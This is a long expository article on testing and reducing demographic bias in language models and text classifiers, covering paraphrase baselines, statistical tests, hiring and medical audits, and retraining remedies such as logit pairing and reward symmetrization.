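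For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to swap or remove the gender in patients' cases, make the patient sound unsure, or add colourful language such as "wow" and "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they needed tests or other resources. The researchers concluded that gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'.

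They based this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the altered one. Higher values are supposed to mean more stable decisions, but they also depend on how varied the answers are. If a model answers "yes" to 99% of cases, its mutual information cannot exceed 0.056, even if it never changes an answer. The limit rises to 0.69 when half the answers are "yes". The models in this study recommended managing at home almost never and extra resources almost always, so their low mutual information may partly reflect one-sided answers.

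Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Llama 3.1 models, 100 patient texts and a paraphrase baseline. They ran 120 tests, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. After a Bonferroni correction within each group of twelve, five tests were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model. None of the gender tests was significant, whether the comparison was the paraphrase baseline or the fixed sentence.

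If no edit had a real excess effect, these thresholds would produce about 0.5 false alarms on average in 120 tests, so the result for colourful language is probably real. The measured effect may be slightly inflated, because GPT-5.2 often could not match very large edits. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, which were mostly changes of style, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a point of the target, and the rest changed too little. For gender, 196 of 200 paraphrases were close enough, so poor matching does not explain why the tests found no excess effect.

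When the edits were compared with repeated sampling, 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed a significant effect, including the gender swap on two of the three questions for the 70B model. Twelve of those 14 were not significant when the edits were compared with paraphrases. Part of this drop may come from differences between the tests, which used different statistics. The paraphrase test was also stricter, because it required the edit to change the output more than a paraphrase did, while the sampling test required only a detectable difference from the original.

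#### Checking that the test can find anything

A test that finds so little may be too strict. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed 87% of its answers and the larger one 96%, and every measure was significant. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. One of the five measures was marginally significant on the smaller model (p = 0.046, without correction), and the other four were not significant.

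The positive control is very easy to pass because it tests for an enormous effect, while fairness testers are usually looking for a small one. As a more demanding check, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in a set of rankings and tried to recover them. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Their estimates for 0.10 and 0.05 were 0.08 and 0.03, but neither could be told apart from zero.

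Yang and colleagues also simulated effects of different sizes, and found that divergence detected moderate effects almost every time, while the flip rate rarely did better than chance. The simulation somewhat exaggerates this advantage because it drew the answers for the flip rate at random from the model's probabilities, which added noise that the divergence calculation did not have. But the results on real biographies were similar. With 1,724 biographies and the smaller Qwen3-8B, the excess flip rate was no longer significant (p = 0.09), but the divergence and the signed effect still were.

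### Decisions about loans, visas and pain relief

The paraphrase baseline has also cast doubt on two well-known findings of discrimination, and here the objection is less convincing.

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues introduced DiscrimEval in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023). It covers 70 decisions, such as whether to grant a visa or a loan, and "yes" is always the better outcome for the person concerned. They described that person using every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts, and measured the log-odds of "yes" from Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Compared with a 60-year-old white man, the model favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were smaller when only a name indicated it.

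They also had a language model rewrite the descriptions in six other styles, including a bulleted list and a version full of typing errors. The size of the effects varied across styles, but their direction was largely the same. Trying many versions in this way is a fair answer to the worry that one particular wording produced the result.

Yang and colleagues ran DiscrimEval on the two Llama 3.1 models and compared 14 other profiles with the 60-year-old white man. On the 70B model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and changing the age to 100 lowered the log-odds by 0.72. But none of the 14 differences was significant on either model when compared with those from paraphrases of equal size. The researchers note that this does not contradict the original result, which concerned Claude.

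The "0 of 14" result is also weaker evidence against discrimination than it appears, because none of the five measures in this analysis shows which group benefits. Suppose a racial label raises the log-odds by one unit in all 70 decisions, while a paraphrase raises them by one unit in half the decisions and lowers them by the same amount in the rest. The two can produce similar divergences, but only the label consistently favours one group. The researchers left out the signed regression because each profile differs from a single reference instead of being swapped in two directions. They could still have subtracted the paraphrase's log-odds from the changed profile's in each decision and run a paired t-test on the differences. They had the data to do this, but they do not report the average shift for the paraphrases.

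The other re-analysis shows that we cannot assume this shift is zero. For *Q-Pain*, Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021) wrote 50 cases in which a patient should receive pain medication, and varied the patient's race and gender across eight profiles. They measured the probability that a language model would refuse it. For GPT-3, this probability ranged from 24.8% for white men to 26.6% for Black women. GPT-2 mostly disadvantaged Asian men.

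When Yang and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, 5 of the 28 comparisons between profiles were significant after correction, down from 7 in the original. They then compared each profile's cases with paraphrases of the same cases, and 18 of the 28 comparisons were significant. This test keeps the sign of each difference, so rewording alone consistently shifted the refusal rate in one direction. Perhaps GPT-5.2's paraphrases share a style that affects GPT-2's output.

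For four of the five significant differences between profiles, paraphrasing also had a significant effect, which the researchers take as a sign that race may not be the cause. But two effects can both differ significantly from zero and still differ from each other. Their signed regression compares the effects directly. With paraphrases as the baseline, it found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian men relative to white men. The regression did not compare Asian with Hispanic men, the pair with the largest GPT-2 gap in their replication, so whether race caused that gap remains open.

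### When a model returns only an answer

Divergence and log-odds require the classifier's probabilities, which companies with closed models often do not provide. Without them, a tester can run each version of the text several times and use the share of "yes" answers as an estimate of the probability. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to free-text answers by encoding sampled answers as representations and testing whether the two sets differ by more than the model's usual variation.

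With only one run per version, the flip rate is a poor guide to small effects. Let $p_0$ be the chance that the model says "yes" to the original and $p_1$ the chance for the changed version. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate for one text is

$$\frac{1}{2}\bigl[2p_0(1-p_0) + 2p_1(1-p_1)\bigr] + (p_1 - p_0)^2.$$

The part in square brackets comes from the model's inconsistency on each version, and the attribute adds only the square of its effect. If changing a patient's race raises the chance of a strong painkiller from 0.50 to 0.60, the model's inconsistency alone produces a flip rate of 0.49. The ten-percentage-point effect raises that rate only to 0.50, an increase that hardly anybody would notice.

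The direction of the changes is much more informative than their number. In McNemar's test, the tester keeps only the texts on which the answer changed and counts how many changed each way. If 22 of 30 changes went against women and 8 in their favour, the p-value would be 0.016, meaning that a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven 1.6% of the time. The test is valid with one run per version, but it needs enough changes. If there were only four, the p-value would be 0.125 even if all of them went the same way. To estimate the effect for one person, the tester has to run both versions of that person's text many times.

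### After a null result

In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report that changing names and other demographic details altered an average of 2.2% of decisions across eleven language models. Changing punctuation or replacing a single word with a synonym in a separate set of control texts altered about 5%. They infer that safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective. By the formula above, we would also expect a modest but consistent preference to produce a flip rate within the noise, so their figures cannot support that conclusion.

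The paraphrase baseline can also hide effects. A "fairly" intense ache may be a little worse than a "somewhat" intense one, and a doctor might take that into account. When a paraphrase alters the meaning, some of the change it causes is legitimate, and the swap must have a larger effect to stand out than if only the wording had changed. Yang and colleagues accept that this makes their tests conservative, and that their medical datasets are small. They therefore interpret their null results as a failure to distinguish the swap from a paraphrase, not as evidence that the attribute has no effect.

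To claim that an effect is negligible, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester decides beforehand what size of effect would matter, then checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin on both sides of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from an earlier study of charitable aid. When five current models ranked job applicants, they estimated a difference of 0.008 places between Black and white names, and the interval stayed within 0.052 places of zero. Since the margin was 0.067, they could rule out an effect as large as the one in the earlier study. For loans and medical triage, they had an 80% chance of detecting true differences of 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.067.

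## What tests of hiring and medical classifiers have found

An average effect near zero can also come from effects that point in opposite directions. Researchers at Bocconi University in Milan found this in *Automating inequality?*, a hiring study published in PNAS in November 2026. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, six language models, including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1, wrote 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations in the US labour market, or 60 for each combination of model and occupation. The researchers varied only the applicant's gender in the prompt. Language models then scored the applicants and recommended salaries.

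In occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, women scored about 2.7% lower than men. In occupations where they hold more than 80%, they scored higher by about the same amount. Across all occupations the gap almost disappeared.

A gap of 2.7% is small, but many applicants score so close to the cut-off that a small loss puts them below it. In a simulation of the first round of screening, women in the occupations with the fewest women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass. Carlos Carrasco Farré, an expert quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), says a model can look fair on average and not be fair in any particular occupation. He thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another.

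An employer who hires only electricians gets no benefit from an advantage for women in nursing, so a tester should look at each occupation. But 98 separate tests would need a Bonferroni threshold of about 0.0005, which only large effects or large samples can meet. It is more efficient to test for a trend. Let $\Delta_i$ be the score of the woman's version of text $i$ minus the score of the man's, $s_i$ the share of women in that occupation, and $\bar{s}$ the average share. Then fit

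$$\Delta_i = \alpha + \gamma\,(s_i - \bar{s}) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average effect and $\gamma$ shows how the effect changes as the share of women rises. The Bocconi results correspond to an $\alpha$ near zero and a positive $\gamma$.

Neither Antipov nor SMC España mentions a paraphrase control. Still, random sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain the results, because it should not favour men in some occupations and women in others according to who usually works there.

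### Gender in the wording of a CV

The models wrote CVs for both women and men, and the women's CVs more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a separate classifier to predict which gender the model had been writing for, which it did correctly 81% of the time.

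Gender therefore affected the scores directly, since the models sometimes scored the same document differently when the researchers switched the stated gender. It also affected them indirectly through the document's wording, which was a mediator. When the models received details of an applicant's education and experience, the CVs they wrote for women and men became more alike, but the bias in scoring remained.

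The 81% applies to text that a language model wrote for a person of a stated gender. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that it does not measure how well an employer could identify a real applicant's gender from a CV. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), an experiment with German CVs, also used text from language models and found that gender, unlike ethnicity, remained easy to recover after anonymisation. A classifier guessed ethnicity correctly for 52.1% of the CVs written by Gemini, barely better than chance.

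The German researchers also compared the CVs with standard lists of assertive and caring words and found no consistent gender difference across models. So a tester who checks anonymised CVs only against such lists could miss a gender signal that a trained classifier would find. Only a change in a screening model's scores can show that the model uses that signal.

### Names and explicit statements

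The Bocconi researchers found that when the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps.

When the researchers signalled gender with a name instead, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in those same occupations, but GPT 5.4 tended to recommend higher pay for women. Testing with only names or only explicit statements would have missed this reversal.

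Asking the models to be neutral made almost no difference, but asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation.

The project's results have also changed over time. *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, a seminar abstract by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), reported that language models discriminate against women, most of all in male-dominated or highly unequal occupations. The later near-zero average may reflect newer models, but confirming this would require running the old and new models through the same test.

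### Realistic context can create a gap

Karvonen and Marks (2025) suspected that earlier tests had used overly simple prompts. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they changed the names on real information technology CVs to signal a different race or gender, then asked models whether to interview the applicant. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, they found very little bias.

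They then added details that a real employer might include: the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The same models now showed differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates. In all the models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, any gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

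The demand for the top 10% may have an effect partly because it makes more decisions close. A slight preference rarely changes an answer when a model accepts almost everybody, but it can decide many cases near a stricter cut-off. This explanation doesn't obviously account for the effect of a company's culture page.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network, comparing Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory, where most students are white. The college affiliation was enough to produce bias. However, the change does not isolate race, because a college can also signal prestige, as they acknowledge, and Morehouse is a men's college. Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the bias, because the models gave neutral-sounding justifications for biased decisions.

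Karvonen and Marks describe no paraphrase control. They did average over four anti-discrimination instructions and try several contexts, and the direction stayed the same, which makes it unlikely that one odd wording caused the result. (They also edited the models' internal representations to reduce the bias.)

Their results are hard to reconcile with the Bocconi study, because the models favoured women even though women are a minority in information technology. Women's share of the field is well above 10%, however, so this is not quite the group in which the Bocconi researchers found the largest disadvantage. The studies also used different models, signals of gender and instructions. Running both sets of prompts on the same CVs and models would show which of these matters.

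### Why the hiring audits disagree

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest of the recent name-swap tests of callbacks, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, with the same education, work history, age and gender. The models used deterministic decoding and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

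The 2023 model GPT-3.5 output "yes" for white names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Of thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. In a similar test of gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of twelve later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for either race or gender.

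Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that training after pretraining caused it. But the audit tested only one model from 2023, and another model from that year, Claude 2.0, already favoured women and non-white people in DiscrimEval. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on the developer as well as the year. The audit also combines all job adverts into one figure per model, so opposite gaps in different occupations could cancel out and produce the null results.

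Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. Given the net gap of 3.01 points, about 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, so most of the changes cancelled out. Because the study used no paraphrase control, nobody can tell how many of the changes came from general instability. The net gap is more reliable, though it could reflect class as well as race.

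Other audits have found preferences both for and against women. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing large language models*, altered real applications for teaching jobs to imply a different race or gender, and found that models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. The preference for women fits the Bocconi pattern, since most teachers are women. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, used 332,044 real job adverts and asked mid-sized open models whether an equally qualified man or woman should get a callback. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. As in the Bocconi study, women did worse in male-dominated occupations and better in those associated with women. But Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found an exception in an audit of Mexican CVs, which showed a preference for women as chief financial officers.

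Results also depend on whether a model compares applicants or rates them one at a time. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs. The models chose CVs with women's names more often even though the applicants' qualifications matched, according to the Manhattan Institute's follow-up report, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. When models rated each CV on its own, the results were closer to parity. The order of the CVs also affected the choice, so testers who compare applicants in pairs should run every pair in both orders.

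#### Salaries and callbacks

A model that invites women more often may still suggest lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. All twelve described the same career, qualifications and skills. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men. Differences by race were less consistent.

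The versions differed in more than names and pronouns. In one pair, the woman was an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while the man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer might reasonably pay those two jobs differently, so this gap does not measure gender alone. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment on 300 CVs with four of the models, varying the descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all four models, whether the model acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. A man's name, title and pronouns raised it in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where the effect of name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap.

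Keita and colleagues added a small baseline of repeated prompts and checked the result under 48 variations of the analysis. Neither step controls for paraphrasing, but the second experiment addresses the most obvious alternative explanation for the result, which was the wording of the descriptions.

| Audit | What changed | What stayed fixed | Result | Check on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bocconi study | Gender stated in the prompt, or a name | Occupation and other conditions | Scores for women from −2.7% to about +2.7% by occupation, near zero overall | None described |
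| Karvonen and Marks | Name, or college affiliation | The rest of the CV and the job prompt | Up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants | Several contexts and instructions, no paraphrases |
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Education, work history and job advert | From 2.12 points for white names to 3.01 for Black names, by model | None |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions | Work history, education and skills | Salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men | Repeated prompts and a separate test of descriptions |

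Both studies of pay found an advantage for men, while most name-swap tests of callbacks on recent models found an advantage for women. A model asked for a salary may be predicting what employers pay, and on average they pay women less. Such a prediction could be accurate and still do harm if an applicant treats it as a fair salary and asks for less. This explanation is untested, but a tester could check it by asking the same model what the applicant is likely to earn and what the applicant should earn.

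### Medical questions with a demographic prefix

The evidence from medicine is weaker. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) tested six language models on 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question without a prefix and with six prefixes that described the patient as a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. One prefix began "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The clinical facts stayed the same. Adding a prefix changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). The rate was lowest for MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, at 16.0%.

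The figure shows that the models' answers are unstable, but it does not show that they are biased, for several reasons:

- The study had no paraphrase control, and in Yang and colleagues' test, paraphrasing alone changed 14.1% of a small model's answers.
- The prefix could add an age as well as a race and sex. If the question did not already open with a patient's age, the program used 45, even before a case about a newborn. It also added a patient to at least one question about statistics.
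- The researchers took 150 questions at random and do not describe removing those in which the patient's sex or race matters clinically. Some changes of answer may have been correct.
- The 20.3% combines all six prefixes and has no direction, so it does not show which group, if any, gets worse answers.

The models could therefore have produced about 1,097 changed answers even if they had treated all six groups identically. There were 900 combinations of model and question. If all six prefixes had changed the answer to the same new one in about 183 of these, and no prefix had changed the answer in the rest, the total would have been about the same.

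Purkayastha and colleagues call their test a stress test, not a clean causal intervention. Comparing the prefixes with each other would be more informative than comparing each with no prefix. "A 45-year-old Black male" and "a 45-year-old White male" have the same length, age and position, so a consistent difference between them would be much better evidence of racial bias. A prefix such as "A 45-year-old patient presents with" could serve as a placebo. The ten runs the researchers kept of each question could provide a baseline for how much answers vary by chance.

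They also looked for stereotypes in the models' explanations and counted 3,128 signs of them. GPT-4o-mini made all these judgements, although it was one of the six models under test, and it put 1,932 of the signs in a category called "Other". No clinician checked the results. These weaknesses and the MedPerturb re-analysis, which found no gender effect beyond that of paraphrasing, leave little firm evidence about the size or direction of demographic bias in medical answers.

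### Real applications and the four-fifths rule

All these hiring audits used invented applicants or altered CVs. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes a 2026 study of real applicants. The researchers followed 3.4 million people who made 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. One company's software assessed every application and showed the employer whether the candidate was recommended. The researchers did not alter any names or text, so the study is not a counterfactual test.

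The researchers looked for adverse impact, which means that a selection procedure recommends one group at a substantially lower rate than another. They used the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. The rule flags a position if

$$\frac{\text{recommendation rate of a group}}{\text{recommendation rate of the most-recommended group}} < 0.8.$$

Researchers studying hiring software found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the software had an adverse impact on their group. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most-favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have gone forward.

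When the researchers pooled all the positions, they found no adverse impact. An invented example with 100 applicants from each group for each job shows how this can happen.

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Finance | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Both together | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |

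The rule flags the finance job, but the pooled figures look perfectly equal because gaps in opposite directions cancel out, as they did in the Bocconi study.

Because the rule uses a ratio, a gap in percentage points does not show whether a classifier would break it. The gap in the Bocconi simulation was 4.8 points. With that gap, if 50% of men pass the first round, 45.2% of women do, and the ratio of 0.90 is above the threshold. If only 20% of men pass, 15.2% of women do, and the ratio of 0.76 is below it. Testers who want to compare an audit with the rule therefore need the selection rates.

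A name-swap test could miss the kind of disparity that the Stanford researchers found. The software could ignore names, as the invented experience-only classifier does, and still recommend far fewer Black applicants because it rewards experience that white applicants more often have. A low ratio also does not show that the software reacted to race, since the groups who applied for a position may have differed in relevant qualifications.

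Using real applications, the Stanford researchers also found that when employers rely on the same vendor, its software can reject the same people everywhere they apply. A test that compares two versions of a CV for one job would not detect this.

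## Retraining a classifier that fails the test

If a test shows that a classifier reacts to a protected attribute, its developer can change what the classifier learns. Garg and colleagues tried three remedies on their toxicity classifier, all of which start from a list of identity terms.

The simplest retraining method is blindness, which replaces every listed term with the same token, IDENTITY. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" then become identical inputs, so they always get the same score. But the classifier also loses the difference between "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", and it may still recognise a group from other words, such as "church" or "temple".

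Counterfactual augmentation keeps the terms and adds altered copies of the comments to the training data, each with the label of the original. If "Some people are straight" is labelled harmless in the data, the classifier also learns from "Some people are gay" with the same label.

Counterfactual logit pairing penalises the classifier whenever the two versions of a comment get different scores. Let $g(x)$ be the log-odds that the classifier assigns to "toxic", $J$ the ordinary training error, and $x'$ a copy of $x$ with its identity terms replaced at random. Training tries to minimise

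$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} |g(x) - g(x')|.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much equal scores matter relative to correct ones. The original classifier scored the sentence about gay people 0.98 and the one about straight people 0.02. These scores correspond to log-odds of 3.89 and −3.89, which differ by 7.78. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty for this pair is about 39, ten times the ordinary error for wrongly scoring a harmless sentence at 0.98.

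| Training | Token fairness gap, trained terms | Token fairness gap, held-out terms | True negative gap | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
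| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The token fairness gaps are for non-toxic comments. The last two columns compare groups by giving the average difference between two identity terms in the share of non-toxic comments the classifier lets through and in the share of toxic comments it catches.

Blindness and strong logit pairing almost eliminate the gap on the 35 terms used in training and barely change AUC. Augmentation does little to reduce the gap, and on artificial non-toxic sentences it increases it from 0.180 to 0.226.

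The strongest penalty reduced the gap by only about a sixth on the 12 terms that the researchers held back. These remedies act mainly on the listed words, so a near-zero gap on those words is weak evidence of a small gap on others. After training with $\lambda = 5$, the average cosine similarity between the network's representations of the listed terms had risen from 0.25 to 0.87, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The classifier had come to treat the listed words almost as synonyms, which need not change how it treats any other word.

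Blindness can even create a new gap between a listed word and an unlisted one, such as the held-out term "Christian". The original classifier gave "Some people are Christian" a score of 0.04 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. After blindness training, the scores were 0.16 and 0.61. Logit pairing gave both sentences 0.14, so its effect sometimes carries over to a new word.

The effect on group fairness was mixed. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) presents augmentation as a way to improve both individual and group fairness. In these results, augmentation made the treatment of harmless comments somewhat more equal between groups but did not change the detection of toxic ones. Blindness and strong logit pairing halved the true negative gap but widened the true positive gap by a quarter or more.

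### Toxic comments that the retrained classifier misses

The remedies that reduced the token fairness gap also made the classifier worse at catching toxic comments that contain identity terms, and this decline did not show up in AUC.

Garg and colleagues compared the original classifier with the one trained at $\lambda = 5$. Among comments with identity terms, the original was right and the retrained one wrong in 83 cases, and the reverse was true in 20. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 and none of the 20 had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that a swapped version would deserve a different score. A classifier that has learned to ignore which group is named will miss comments that are toxic only because of the group they attack. In the other 56 cases, the original classifier may have relied on the identity word as a sign of toxicity, and the retrained one may have had too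 little other evidence.

The researchers tried applying the penalty only to comments labelled non-toxic, where asymmetric pairs are rarer, but this did not work. With $\lambda = 1$, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, although the penalty never applied to them. The restricted penalty also pushes the representations of the listed words together (to an average similarity of 0.81 at $\lambda = 5$). The network starts from the same representation of a word in every comment, so this change affects toxic comments too.

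### The Carleton College replication

In *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues at Carleton College repeated the experiment. The original evaluation comments were private, so they used the public Civil Comments collection. They also had to guess some details of the network.

| Training | Original, trained terms | Replication, trained terms | Original, held-out terms | Replication, held-out terms |
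|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.140 | 0.064 | 0.091 | 0.175 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.179 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.024 | 0.087 | 0.126 |
| Logit pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.076 | 0.035 |

Blindness again did not help with held-out terms. Augmentation worked much better than in the original paper, perhaps partly because of the number of copies. The replication added every possible swap, up to 34 per term, while the original paper does not specify how many it used. When Zeng and colleagues added only one random swap per comment, the gap on trained terms was 0.056 instead of 0.024.

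Logit pairing seems to generalise far better here, reducing the gap on held-out terms by 80%. But the classifier achieved this by labelling most comments non-toxic, and it caught far fewer toxic comments than the original study suggested it would. A classifier that gives every text the same score has a gap of zero on any list of words. The researchers suspect that the mismatch between training and evaluation comments worsened the drop in detection, and they question whether logit pairing works well on every dataset. A developer should therefore try several values of $\lambda$ on comments like those the classifier will receive, and measure the share of toxic comments caught as well as the gap.

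### Training only on plausible pairs

If the penalty does harm by forcing equal scores on pairs that deserve different ones, a developer can try to remove those pairs before training. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, did this automatically. A post telling Mexicans to go back to their own countries is still hateful if it names Hispanics instead, but makes little sense about women. They had the language model GPT-2 compute how probable each version of a post was, and kept a swap only if the new version was at least as probable as the original:

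$$P(x) \le P(x').$$

GPT-2 has learned common stereotypes from its training text. It should therefore assign a lower probability to a stereotyped sentence about terrorism when the sentence names another group instead of Muslims, and the filter would discard that swap.

They then trained BERT classifiers with logit pairing on posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a classifier catches with the share of the posts it flags that are hateful. The last two columns give the average differences between swapped sentences for the Gab classifiers, on the paper's own scale.

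| Training | F1, Gab | F1, Stormfront | Difference, neutral sentences | Difference, stereotyped sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 73.3 | 78.5 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| Penalty on all swaps of non-hateful posts | 70.0 | 77.6 | 1.98 | 0.76 |
| Penalty on plausible swaps only | 73.3 | 82.0 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Filtering avoided the loss of accuracy that the unfiltered penalty caused. It also made scores more equal on neutral template sentences, where they should be equal.

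The last column is harder to interpret because the difference on stereotyped sentences fell as far with the filter as without it, even though the filter was meant to let the classifier treat such sentences differently depending on the group. The researchers count the smaller difference as an improvement. Part of it may be, since some of these sentences are stereotypes without being hateful. But the fall may also come from the problem Garg and colleagues ran into, where the classifier treats the listed words as near-synonyms in every context.

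The filter is also only a rough guide to meaning. When the researchers chose which of two swaps better preserved a post's meaning, they agreed with GPT-2 in 63% of cases, compared with 50% expected from guessing. GPT-2 ranked the original term first in only 2.9% of posts, so nearly every post kept at least one swap. Common words are also more probable than rare ones, so a swap to a frequently mentioned group may pass the filter for that reason alone.

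### Language models trained by reward

Developers usually train a general-purpose language model to give answers that people prefer. A separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the answers. In GRPO, a common form of this training, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

Demir, Shen and colleagues explain in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) why this does not make a model treat groups alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives a technical answer 5 points and a reassuring one 4 when the prompt mentions a man. When the prompt mentions a woman, it gives the technical answer 3 and the reassuring one 4. GRPO compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so it will teach the model to be technical with men and reassuring with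 women.

They measured this tendency in Skywork, the reward model they used. It scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, or a man instead of a woman. That preference is harmless in GRPO because it raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally and so cancels out. But answers also scored higher when paired with the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This bonus does not cancel out, and it rewards the model for tailoring its answers to the group.

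The researchers tested four ways of linking the two prompts in a pair:

- Response matching penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It is close to logit pairing, but it also penalises harmless differences such as "he" and "she".
- Reward symmetrization swaps the gendered or racial words in an answer, scores the result under the other prompt, and uses the average of the two rewards. An answer with rewards of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5.
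- Reward expectation matching penalises the difference between the average rewards under the two prompts. Because reward models have no common scale across prompts, part of that difference may have nothing to do with the answers.
- Transformed reward expectation matching scores both sets of answers under the same prompt, so that differences in scale cancel.

For the last of these, let $y$ be an answer to prompt $x$, $y'$ an answer to its counterpart $x'$, $r$ the reward, and $\tau$ the program that swaps the words. The penalty is

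$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2.$$

The difference in average reward between the two groups would be zero if the model wrote the same answers for both, apart from the swapped words. It could also be zero if the answers differed in content but received the same average reward, so a difference of zero does not guarantee equal treatment.

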